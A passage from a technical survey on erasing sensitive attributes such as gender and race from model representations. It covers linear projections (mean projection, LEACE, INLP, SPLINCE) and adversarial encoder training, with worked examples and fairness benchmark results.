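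No one seems to have independently repeated the activation edit on résumés. The closest follow-up concerns film recommendations. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age. They found the direction each hint added to the activations and removed it while three models recommended films. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the hints' influence up to 9.2 times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics did. On Mistral 7B, the instruction sometimes increased their influence.

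In that comparison, Yan and colleagues multiplied activations by $I-\alpha uu^T$, which is a projection that deletes the direction only when $\alpha=1$. The 9.2 comes from $\alpha=5$, which flips the sign of the component along $u$ and makes it four times as large, so the edit pushes the model away from the hint instead of making it neutral.

The edits were also imprecise. Yan and colleagues tried to remove one attribute's influence while leaving another's intact in 18 combinations of model and attributes. Stereotyped recommendations for the target attribute fell significantly in seven combinations, but the other attribute's influence stayed unchanged in only three of those seven. In one Qwen3-8B test, removing race lowered the share of race-stereotyped films by 13 points and the share of age-stereotyped films by 10. Yan and colleagues did not test whether a linear probe could still recover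 the user's race, gender or age from the edited activations.

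## Projections that do not need the group label when they are used

Direction removal multiplies every person's feature vector by the same $p\times p$ matrix $P$, so it needs group labels only to fit $P$. Bolukbasi and colleagues took their gender direction from ten word pairs, and Karvonen and Marks took theirs from rescaled averages, but neither choice guarantees that a linear probe will fail afterwards. Every choice that does guarantee this satisfies one condition on the group means.

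### Equal group means and linear guardedness

A representation is linearly guarded for $Z$ if no linear predictor of $Z$ beats a constant guess. Belrose et al. (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when every group has the same mean vector.

Equal means are enough for a linear predictor with the score $\eta(x)=b+w^Tx$ and a loss that is convex in the score, such as squared error or the log loss of logistic regression. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within a group with mean $\mu_z$ is at least the loss at the group's average score, $b+w^T\mu_z$. If every group has the same mean, they all have the same average score. A predictor that always outputs that score does at least as well as the original one, so using the features doesn't improve the prediction.

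For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats a constant under any convex loss. Then logistic regression cannot beat one either. Code the two groups as 1 and 0, and let $q$ be the predicted probability of group 1. The derivative of the log loss with respect to the score is $q-z$. If the best weights are $w=0$, the derivatives of the average loss with respect to $b$ and $w$ must both vanish there:

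$$\mathbb E[q-Z]=0,\qquad \mathbb E[(q-Z)X]=0 .$$

With $w=0$ the probability $q$ is the same for everyone, so the first equation gives $q=\Pr(Z=1)$. The second then becomes

$$\Pr(Z=1)\,\mathbb E[X]=\mathbb E[ZX]=\Pr(Z=1)\,\mathbb E[X\mid Z=1].$$

Dividing by $\Pr(Z=1)$ shows that group 1 has the same mean as the whole population, so the other group must too. With more than two groups, the same argument works for each group.

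The theorem depends on the loss being convex. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier definition, which requires that no linear classifier be more accurate than always guessing the larger group. Equal means do not ensure this. In the original four-person table, features 2 and 3 have equal means in both groups, but the rule "first group if their sum exceeds 1" is right for three of the four people. Ordinary training would not find this rule, because it minimises a convex loss, but someone searching over cut-offs could.

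The covariance of the projected features with the label is $P\Sigma_{XZ}$, where the cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ holds the covariance of every feature with every label column. The projected groups have equal means, and the projected data are therefore linearly guarded, exactly when $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$. For two groups, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is a single column parallel to the difference between the group means, $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$, so $P$ must map $\delta$ to zero. For $g$ groups, $P$ must map all the differences between group means to zero, and these span at most $g-1$ dimensions. The methods differ in what $P$ does to the other directions, which this condition does not determine.

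As with OG, the guarantee is exact only for the sample used to fit $P$.

### Deleting the difference between the means

Mean projection is the simplest solution. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed deleting the direction $\delta$ and nothing else:

$$P=I-\frac{\delta\delta^T}{\delta^T\delta}.$$

Spectral attribute removal (SAL), a method by Shao, Ziser and Cohen, extends this to more groups. It computes the SVD of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ and deletes the left singular vectors $u_1,\dots,u_r$, which are directions in feature space:

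$$P=I-\sum_{j=1}^r u_ju_j^T .$$

If $r$ equals the rank of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, all group means become equal. A smaller $r$ leaves some of them different. With two groups there is only one singular vector, parallel to $\delta$, so SAL and mean projection are the same.

Fair PCA, the method of Kleindessner and colleagues, also compresses the data. Like PCA, it searches for the top $k$ directions $U$, but it adds the constraint $Z^TXU=0$, with $Z$ centred, so each direction must be orthogonal to $X^TZ$. For two groups, $X^TZ$ is again parallel to $\delta$. Let $R$ be a matrix whose $p-1$ columns form an orthonormal basis of the allowed directions. Every valid $U$ then has the form $R\Lambda$, and the best $\Lambda$ consists of the top $k$ eigenvectors of $R^TX^TXR$. Fair PCA is therefore mean projection followed by ordinary PCA, and it takes about as long as PCA.

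The constraint leaves at most $p-1$ dimensions with two groups, and each further group lowers this limit by one. The reductions add up across attributes, so removing sex with two categories and race with five leaves at most $p-5$ dimensions.

Kleindessner and colleagues also suggest a way to trade some fairness for accuracy. They append the ordinary PCA scores, multiplied by a small number $\lambda$, to the fair ones. A model trained with a penalty on large weights can make little use of the shrunken columns. But any $\lambda$ above zero breaks linear guardedness, because a model without such a penalty can scale those columns back up.

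Deleting a whole direction can remove more than the group difference. The table below shows the four-person example with the first feature changed so that people also differ within each group.

| Person | $Z$ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| D | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 |

The group means are (1.5, 0, 0) and (−1.5, 0, 0), so $\delta$ points along feature 1. Mean projection sets that feature to zero, for a squared change of 10. Residualization subtracts only $1.5Z$ and leaves 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, for a squared change of 9. Residualization therefore preserves the difference between A and B, which is unrelated to their group.

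The same gap appears after compression to one dimension. Fair PCA keeps only feature 2 and has a squared error of 11. The corrected version of OG, which residualizes and then truncates, has a squared error of 10.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Before these one-step methods, Ravfogel and colleagues had introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict $Z$ and deletes the direction of the classifier's weights. It then trains a second classifier on what remains, deletes its direction too, and continues until new classifiers do no better than guessing. For a two-group attribute, each round removes one direction. The weight vectors of successive rounds are at right angles, so after $m$ rounds, with each $w_j$ scaled to length one,

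$$P=I-\sum_{j=1}^m w_jw_j^T .$$

INLP usually needs many rounds because the direction that best predicts the label is generally not the difference between the group means. If the classifier is a linear regression, the first weight vector on the modified table is proportional to (2, −1, 0). The combination $2x_1-x_2$ predicts the label perfectly, since it equals 3 for A and B and −3 for C and D. Deleting this direction leaves $x_1+2x_2$, with values 4, −1, 1 and −4. The groups still average 1.5 and −1.5, so a second round has to delete that direction too. This leaves only feature 3, so INLP has removed feature 2 even though it had the same mean in both groups.

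Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word embeddings, and a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten directions from hand-picked word pairs such as "she" and "he" reduced it only to 80.7%. This is good evidence for learning the directions from labelled data. INLP did less about the problem Gonen and Goldberg raised, as the correlation between a profession's original bias and the bias of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

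Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that a single mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less. INLP scored better on WEAT, which tests the association between groups of words such as male names and career terms. But most of INLP's effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender in the embedding, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubted that the extra rounds were removing subtler forms of gender bias.

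### Changing the data as little as possible

LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", achieves linear guardedness with the smallest possible average squared change to the features. Its formula is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}W(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean and $W$ is a whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the features' covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XX}$. (The plus sign denotes a pseudoinverse, which also works when some features are redundant.) The steps are to centre the features, whiten them so that they are uncorrelated and have variance one, and project them onto the directions that correlate with $Z$. LEACE then undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from $x$. Like full-rank SAL, it removes as many dimensions as $\Sigma_{XZ}$ has rank, which is one for two groups.

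The formula is easier to interpret for two groups. Let $\hat z(x)$ be the prediction of the centred label from a linear regression on the features. The formula then simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\Sigma_{XZ}\,\frac{\hat z(x)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat z)} .$$

On the modified table, the regression gives $\hat z=(2x_1-x_2)/3$, which is exactly 1 or −1, and $\Sigma_{XZ}=(1.5,0,0)$. The new value of feature 1 is therefore

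$$x_1-1.5\cdot\frac{2x_1-x_2}{3}=0.5\,x_2 ,$$

or 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5. This is the same as residualization, without using anyone's label. LEACE recovers the within-group part of feature 1 from feature 2, which varies along with it. A new person with a value of −1 on feature 2 gets −0.5 on feature 1 whatever their group.

LEACE is an oblique projection, which moves points along $\delta$ but not at right angles to the subspace where they land. The condition $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$ fixes only the direction to delete, so the subspace can still be chosen. Earlier researchers had assumed that the best projection must be orthogonal, because an orthogonal projection sends each point to the nearest point of a subspace, but this reasoning applies only once the subspace is fixed. In a four-point example, Belrose and colleagues show that an oblique projection halves the mean squared change, from 2 to 1.

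They also derive the best edit for someone who does know every label, which they call Oracle LEACE:

$$x'=x-\Sigma_{XZ}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}(z-\bar z),$$

where $\Sigma_{ZZ}$ is the covariance matrix of the label columns and $\bar z$ their mean. This is the residual from a least-squares regression of the features on $Z$, plus a constant that restores the original mean. On centred data the constant is zero, and Oracle LEACE is plain residualization. OG is therefore Oracle LEACE applied to a truncated SVD.

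For two groups, LEACE's formula replaces the true label in Oracle LEACE's with the regression's prediction and divides by the prediction's variance instead of the label's. If the regression explains a share $R^2$ of the label's variance, LEACE's mean squared change is $1/R^2$ times that of Oracle LEACE. In the table $R^2$ is 1, so the two methods agree. With an $R^2$ of 0.25, LEACE's mean squared change would be four times as large as Oracle LEACE's. Knowing the labels therefore helps least when the representation encodes the attribute strongly, as image models do with sex in chest X-rays.

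### When the smaller change helps

LEACE replaces feature 1 with half of feature 2. A linear model that already has feature 2 gains no information from this, so LEACE preserves no more linear information here than deleting feature 1 would. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves the general result. If two projections delete the same directions, a linear or logistic regression retrained on the projected data makes identical predictions with either, as long as the training has no weight penalty and a unique solution. Someone who plans to retrain this way can use mean projection or SAL and skip whitening.

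The choice between mean projection and LEACE matters when the later model is trained with a weight penalty, and it matters even more when that model stays frozen. For example, if a frozen model scores people using only feature 1, everyone in the table scores zero after mean projection, but A and C still score above B and D after LEACE.

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE and SAL on frozen language models. They erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the input to every layer and measured the prediction loss in bits per byte of text. For the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 with LEACE and to 3.16 with SAL. The loss with SAL was worse than the 2.90 that a predictor would score using only token frequencies, without any context. Deleting the same number of random directions had no measurable effect.

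Oblique projections can make vectors longer, and in some layers the activations grew until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by averaging the LEACE matrix with the SAL matrix where necessary. Both matrices satisfy $P\Sigma_{XZ}=0$, so any weighted average of them does too.

### Gender in short biographies

The usual benchmark for these methods is Bias in Bios, which De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. It contains short biographies from the web, each labelled with gender and one of 28 professions, and the task is to predict the profession. Ravfogel and colleagues used 393,423 of them. The main fairness measure is the gap in true positive rates between men and women in the same profession, such as how much more often the classifier recognises male surgeons than female surgeons. The table gives the root mean square of these gaps across all professions.

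| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| INLP, FastText word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| INLP, BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE, BERT | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, BERT, classifier refitted | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

These results date from 2020 and 2023, and BERT is now an old language model, but they shaped how researchers saw the two methods. INLP halved the gap on BERT but took 300 rounds and lowered accuracy by almost 6 points. LEACE reduced the gap by about as much while removing only one direction and lowering accuracy by 2 points. After LEACE, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. No INLP run in that comparison achieved this, although some removed as many as 100 directions.

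Before erasure, gaps tended to favour the more common gender in a profession. For FastText vectors, the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women was 0.896, and INLP lowered it to 0.425. De-Arteaga and colleagues had tried deleting names and pronouns from the biographies, but with a similar representation the correlation was still 0.71. The remaining words still indicated gender, just as other columns can still indicate race after the race column is deleted.

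The last row of the table shows that refitting the classifier after LEACE brought back most of the gap in true positive rate, even though the representation was still linearly guarded. LEACE equalises the mean representations of men and women overall, but the gap is between men and women in the same profession, whose means can still differ. A refitted classifier can learn to use those differences.

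Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem. On this dataset, they trained the gender classifier in each round only on people from one randomly chosen profession. That may explain why the gaps stayed low with INLP, even though it also retrains the final layer. Kleindessner and colleagues offer a simpler option for yes-or-no tasks, fitting the projection only on people whose true label is favourable.

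### The cost when the group and the task overlap

Removing $\delta$ does little harm if $\delta$ is unrelated to the task. But if most of the women in a dataset are nurses and most of the men are surgeons, the difference between the gender means is largely the difference between nurses and surgeons.

Ravfogel and colleagues varied this overlap with tweets in African American English and Standard American English, each either happy or sad. When the two dialects were equally common in both classes, INLP lowered accuracy only from 0.76 to 0.75, and the gap in true positive rates between dialects from 0.19 to 0.16. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.67 and the gap from 0.45 to 0.15. Some of that loss in accuracy was unavoidable, since the original classifier could score well by recognising the dialect. But 0.67 is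 well below the 0.75 accuracy after INLP in the balanced data, which suggests that INLP also removed information about sentiment.

In *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024) applied LEACE to the last hidden layer of a frozen classifier, using a two-profession subset of Bias in Bios in which gender and profession were strongly linked. Accuracy fell from 96.7% to 60.5%. A plausible explanation is that the last layer of a two-class model encodes little besides the class, so the direction that separates the genders is nearly the same as the one that separates the professions.

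As a remedy, they computed each prediction with and without LEACE erasure, and used the erased version only if the two predicted distributions differed by more than a threshold. This kept accuracy at 92.0% and raised their fairness score, based on true positive rates, from 90.4 to 94.5, though with a large spread between training runs. Linear guardedness no longer holds for this mixture of predictions, because the unchanged ones still use the original representation.

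### Preserving the covariance with the task label

Holstege and colleagues looked for a projection that keeps linear guardedness but protects the task. Their method is called SPLINCE (SPLICE in the June 2025 version of the paper). It minimises the same squared change as LEACE under two constraints:

$$P\Sigma_{XZ}=0,\qquad P\Sigma_{XY}=\Sigma_{XY}.$$

The second constraint keeps every feature's covariance with the task label $Y$ exactly as it was. The solution is

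$$P=W^{+}V(U^TV)^{-1}U^TW .$$

After whitening, the columns of $U$ span the space orthogonal to the directions that correlate with $Z$. The columns of $V$ span the directions that correlate with $Y$, plus all directions orthogonal to both the $Z$ and $Y$ directions. No solution exists if the two sets of correlated directions overlap, because $P$ would have to both delete and preserve a shared direction.

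Suppose the task label in the modified table is 1 for A, B and C and −1 for D. The covariance of feature 1 with $Y$ is 1, and LEACE lowers it to 0.25. SPLINCE leaves features 2 and 3 unchanged and replaces feature 1 with $1.25x_2-1.5x_3$, which gives A, B, C and D the values 0.5, −0.5, 2 and −2. Both groups still average zero, and the covariance with $Y$ is 1 again. But C moves from −1 to 2, and the squared change is 13.5, compared with 9 for LEACE and 10 for deleting the feature.

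The new feature is again a combination of features 2 and 3, so by Holstege and colleagues' theorem, SPLINCE makes no difference to a linear model retrained without a weight penalty. They therefore tested it with a penalty and on frozen models. The first test used Bias in Bios, and the task was to recognise professors. They strengthened the link between being a professor and being male in the training data and removed it from the test data. As the link grew stronger, SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the worst-performing combination of gender and profession.

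The second test used frozen Llama models and sentences about people in various occupations. The aim was to remove stereotypes (plumbers are men) but keep facts (a waitress is a woman). Each occupation had a score for each kind of association with men, and the researchers estimated how much a one-unit increase in a score multiplies the odds that the next word is "he" rather than "she". All three projections cut the multiplier for stereotypes from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.8 and 0.9. The multipliers for facts differed much more:

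| | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE kept more factual information than LEACE in every model. However, it made the two Llama 2 models rely on facts over 50% more than they originally did and made Llama 3 rely on them about 30% less, so a model's behaviour can evidently change even when the covariance does not. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when SPLINCE should beat LEACE, and that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, where large changes to the activations do more damage.

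### Restoring shared directions one at a time

Another approach gives up some of the guarantee deliberately. Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis*, start from sufficient dimension reduction, a family of statistical methods that look for a few combinations of features containing everything the features reveal about an outcome. They find one such subspace for $Y$ and another for $Z$. Their method, Sequential Fair Projection (SFP), first keeps only directions that help to predict $Y$ and are at right angles to the subspace for $Z$. It then adds back directions that the two subspaces share. With $m$ shared directions restored, the projection is

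$$P^{(m)}=\tilde B\tilde B^T+\sum_{j=1}^m\phi_j\phi_j^T ,$$

where the columns of $\tilde B$ are the directions kept at the start and the $\phi_j$ are the shared ones. The user trains a model for each $m$ and picks the one with the smallest violation of demographic parity among those with at least 95% of the original accuracy. Shi and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable prediction error never rises as $m$ grows. Because $m$ is a whole number, there are only a few models to compare.

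They also state that with $m=0$ the best prediction is fully independent of $Z$. This holds only if the deleted and remaining parts of the representation are independent of each other, which is true of independent, normally distributed features but not in general. On the modified table, one of the standard estimators they suggest would choose (2, −1, 0) as the direction for $Z$, as the first round of INLP does, and the group means would still differ after that direction is removed. An earlier paper, *Learning Fair Representations for Kernel Models* (Tan, Yeom and colleagues, 2019), avoids this problem by keeping only directions along which the data are uncorrelated with the part that predicts $Z$, which on this table means features 2 and 3. Its method controls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy with an angle between subspaces instead of a count of directions.

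On the Adult data, Shi and colleagues report that SFP reduced the demographic parity gap between men and women from 17.4 to 3.8 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. INLP and two related projections had gaps of 4 to 5 points and accuracies between 68% and 73%. These comparisons are weak evidence for SFP, because the other three projections were all less accurate than a classifier that always predicts low income (about 75%). SFP's reported accuracy is only 91% of the original, so the selection rule for this dataset must have been looser than the stated 95%.

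SFP did better on Bank, a dataset about whether clients of a Portuguese bank would subscribe to a deposit, with age as the sensitive attribute. It lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 89.7% and the parity gap from 6.7 points to 0.5, while INLP's accuracy was 70.1%. Close to nine in ten clients did not subscribe, so always predicting "no" would be almost 90% accurate, and INLP's much lower accuracy again suggests a badly tuned baseline.

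### Measuring similarity between people

A 2026 paper instead uses a projection of this kind for individual fairness, the principle from Dwork and colleagues that a model must treat similar people similarly. Applying the principle requires a measure of similarity, and distance between raw features is a poor one. Two equally qualified applicants can be far apart merely because their proxies for sex differ.

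Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, project the features before measuring distances. They standardise each feature, compute the mean vector of every sensitive group, take an SVD of the matrix of these means, and delete the directions it gives. They fit this projection on the training data and apply it unchanged to the test data. For two groups, this is mean projection on standardised features. For more groups, it matches full-rank SAL if they delete every direction with a nonzero singular value.

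They then connect people who are close together after the projection and a further rescaling, and add a penalty when a person's prediction differs from the weighted average of their neighbours' predictions. On Adult, predictions differed from that average by more than 0.005 for about 18% of people with this penalty and 50% with SenSR, a competing method. SenSR had a higher balanced accuracy, at 0.77 against 0.74. All the methods compared used the projected features, so the experiment measures the effect of the penalty but not of the projection. Zhao and Ng also warn that a model's predictions can be consistent among neighbours and still show large gaps between groups.

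## Training an encoder against an adversary

The projections so far start from a finished representation. Adversarial training changes the network that produces the representation while it is still learning its task. It uses three networks. An encoder $h$ turns an input $x$ into a representation $h(x)$, a task head $c$ predicts $Y$ from that representation, and an adversary $a$ predicts $Z$ from it. Training looks for

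$$\min_{h,c}\ \max_{a}\ \ \mathbb E\big[\ell(c(h(x)),y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\ell(a(h(x)),z)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is a loss such as the log loss and $\lambda$ sets how much weight removal gets. The adversary makes the expression larger by predicting $Z$ well. The encoder makes it smaller by helping the task head and by making the adversary's predictions worse. A flexible adversary can detect nonlinear traces of $Z$ as well as linear ones, so the aim is full independence rather than zero covariance.

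Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied this idea to fairness. They added a fourth network, a decoder that reconstructs the input, so that the representation could serve more than one task. The training objective needs some term that rewards keeping information, because an encoder that gives everyone the same representation defeats every adversary. Training the adversary to its optimum after each change to the encoder would take too long, so they alternated single steps of each, without a proof that this converges. The encoder gets a weak training signal if the adversary is too good and an uninformative one if it is poor.

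A gradient reversal layer removes the need to alternate between updating the encoder and the adversary. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced it in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) to make data from two sources indistinguishable to a network. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary and passes the representation through unchanged. During backpropagation, it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$, so a single training step improves the adversary and updates the encoder to make the adversary's task harder.

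Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, 2018) gave the adversary the model's predictions instead of its representation. On the Adult data, they came very close to equality of odds (equal true and false positive rates for men and women) with little loss of accuracy. This protects the output of one model, but its internal representation can still encode sex. Madras, Creager and colleagues (*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, 2018) applied the adversary to the representation again and matched its loss to the fairness criterion. For demographic parity, they averaged the adversary's errors within each group, so that a small group counts as much as a large one. For equality of odds, they averaged within each combination of group and task label.

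### What a fresh classifier recovers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked whether the information was gone. They trained encoders to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, as labeled by its emojis, or whether it mentioned another user, after deleting the emojis and user names from the text. For race, they used 166,000 training tweets in African American or Standard American English, with dialect as a stand-in for the author's race. For age and gender, they used 160,000 tweets from a collection covering 436 people. Every combination of task label and attribute was equally common, so random guessing would be right half the time.

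With gradient reversal, the adversary's accuracy stayed within 4 points of 50%, so the attribute appeared to have been removed. Elazar and Goldberg then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on its output to predict the attribute. The table compares encoders trained with and without an adversary.

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, without | Task accuracy, with | Attribute recovered, without | Attribute recovered, with |
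|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The new classifier had the same architecture and training tweets as the adversary. The important difference is probably that the encoder was fixed while the new classifier trained. During adversarial training the encoder changes at every step, so it can lower the current adversary's accuracy by moving information about race elsewhere in the representation. The adversary's accuracy may therefore be at chance only because the adversary has not yet adapted to the encoder's latest changes.

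Overfitting doesn't explain the result. New classifiers also recovered the attributes from the encoders' training tweets, with accuracies between 58.1% and 64.3% on a held-out tenth of them. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, accuracy for race in the sentiment task rose to 59.7%.

Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, larger values of $\lambda$, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries lowered the accuracy of recovering race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but the encoder could not learn the task at all with ten adversaries or with $\lambda$ set to 5. No setting worked best for every attribute, and none removed all the sensitive information. When 80% of one sentiment class and 20% of the other came from one dialect group, a single adversary left race recoverable with 60.6% accuracy. Five adversaries reduced this to 58.6% but also lowered task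 accuracy by 5 points, and larger adversaries gave worse results.

The tweets for which the new classifiers consistently predicted race correctly contained rarer words than the others. Such words appear too rarely in training for the adversary to have much effect on how the encoder represents them.

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, re-examined the age and gender results in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They reproduced the leakage on the original collection, though it was smaller. They then applied the classifiers trained to recover age and gender to text from elsewhere. On tweets by 100 new authors, accuracy for gender was 52.6%, not significantly better than guessing. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, accuracy was mostly between 48% and 51%, with one exception of 55.1% for age in blogs. Classifiers did no better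 on the new text when the encoder had been trained without an adversary. The leakage of age and gender therefore seems to come largely from quirks of one sample, such as what a few hundred people happened to tweet about.

This narrows the original finding without overturning it. Barrett and colleagues did not revisit race, where the leakage was largest for the mention task and the labels depend on dialect, which is more likely to carry over to new text. Their test also reuses an old classifier on new material. Someone with labelled blogs could train a new classifier on the encoded blogs, and it might find signals that were not useful in the original data. Barrett and colleagues say their results don't settle whether adversarial training works. Both papers support testing a frozen encoder by training a new classifier on its output and checking that classifier on people from outside the sample.

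### When the encoder is a projection

The moving target disappears if the encoder is simple enough to solve the game exactly. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, kept the representation fixed and let the "encoder" be an orthogonal projection $P$ that deletes $k$ directions. The adversary is a linear model with weights $\theta$. There is no task head, and the limit on $k$ does the work of preserving information:

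$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(z_i,\theta^TPx_i\big).$$

For linear regression with squared loss, they proved that deleting the single direction $X^Tz$ is optimal. With two groups and centred data, this is equivalent to mean projection.

They found no formula for logistic regression. The set of projections is awkward to search because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. Their method, R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), therefore searches a larger set that includes these averages, namely the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $p-k$. It takes a gradient step for $\theta$, then one for $P$, and then moves $P$ back to the nearest matrix in the set.

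The theorem on linear guardedness, published a year later, shows that R-LACE's approximate gradient search is unnecessary for two groups. Mean projection, which finds the direction to remove by subtracting one group's average from the other's, leaves the adversary with exactly the worst possible result. If the adversary has an intercept, mean projection is the only orthogonal projection with $k=1$ that does this.

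The experiments are still useful because they include adversarial training on the same data. The table shows results for Bias in Bios, with BERT fine-tuned to predict professions and the gap between men and women measured as before. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy.

| | Gender recovered | Profession accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 |
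| Same, R-LACE with one direction | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 |
| Trained against a linear adversary | 99.2% | 84.9% | 0.124 |
| Trained against a neural adversary | 99.6% | 84.9% | 0.128 |

Both adversaries ended training close to chance, yet a new classifier recovered gender almost perfectly, a much worse failure than with the tweets. The projection hid gender from linear classifiers without visibly reducing accuracy. But it barely changed the gap between genders, because their means can still differ within a profession.

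OG also fits the adversarial framework if Edwards and Storkey's setup is changed to drop the task head, use a linear decoder with $k$ orthonormal directions, and let the encoder see the group label. A linear adversary with squared loss then does no better than a constant guess exactly when $Z^TS=0$. The decoder's error is $\|X-SU^T\|_F^2$, and minimizing it under this constraint is the problem OG is meant to solve. The optimal encoder is the corrected version of OG, which residualizes before truncating.

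### An eigenvalue solution with a task

*On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) solves a version of the adversarial problem that keeps the task head. The encoder can be any linear map, and the task head and adversary are both linear regressions with squared loss. The objective is neither convex nor differentiable, but it has an exact solution.

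The solution is easiest to see when the features are already white (uncorrelated, with variance one). The best regression error for $Y$ is then the variance of $Y$ minus the squared length of $\Sigma_{XY}$ after projection onto the subspace the encoder keeps. The same holds for $Z$ with $\Sigma_{XZ}$. Only the subspace matters, because a regression can undo any invertible mixing of coordinates within it. If the columns of $G$ are an orthonormal basis of the subspace, and the task and the adversary have weights $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, the problem becomes

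$$\min_G\ \operatorname{Tr}(G^TBG),\qquad B=\lambda\,\Sigma_{XZ}\Sigma_{XZ}^T-(1-\lambda)\,\Sigma_{XY}\Sigma_{XY}^T .$$

The optimal $G$ consists of the eigenvectors of $B$ with negative eigenvalues. These are the directions whose value for the task outweighs what they reveal about the group.

Dividing each column of the first four-person table by its standard deviation makes the table white. The task label is again 1 for people A, B and C and −1 for D, so $\Sigma_{XZ}=(1,0,0)$ and $\Sigma_{XY}=(0.5,0.5,-0.5)$. The matrix $B$ has one negative eigenvalue for every $\lambda$ below 1, and the encoder outputs one number per person.

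| $\lambda$ | Variance of that number explained by $Z$ | Variance of $Y$ explained by that number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 88% |
| close to 1 | 0% | 67% |

In the last row, the numbers for A, B, C and D are proportional to 0, 0, 1 and −1. Both groups average zero, but squaring the numbers identifies everyone's group, so training against a linear adversary protects only against linear predictors here too.

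If the encoder is linear, both predictors are linear regressions with squared loss, and the features are white, the adversarial optimum is an orthogonal projection, up to a change of coordinates within the subspace. If the features are not white, the encoder whitens them before projecting, which is generally an oblique projection in the original coordinates, as with LEACE. R-LACE gives an orthogonal projection because it is restricted to orthogonal projections. No comparable result covers a neural encoder trained against a neural adversary.

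The number of negative eigenvalues cannot exceed the number of task columns, so a yes-or-no task leaves only one dimension. Such a representation is of little use for other tasks, unlike the output of OG or LEACE. Sadeghi and colleagues got one dimension for Adult. A logistic regression on it predicted income with 84.1% accuracy, against 85.0% from the raw data, and a small neural network predicted sex with 67.4% accuracy, the same as always guessing "male".

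That last figure is weak evidence of removal. Men are a majority even among the low earners in Adult, so someone who knew only each person's true income class would still do best by always guessing "male". A representation consisting of only the income label would therefore pass this test, even though the share of high earners is about 20 points higher among men than among women. The AUC or the average prediction in each group would have been more informative.

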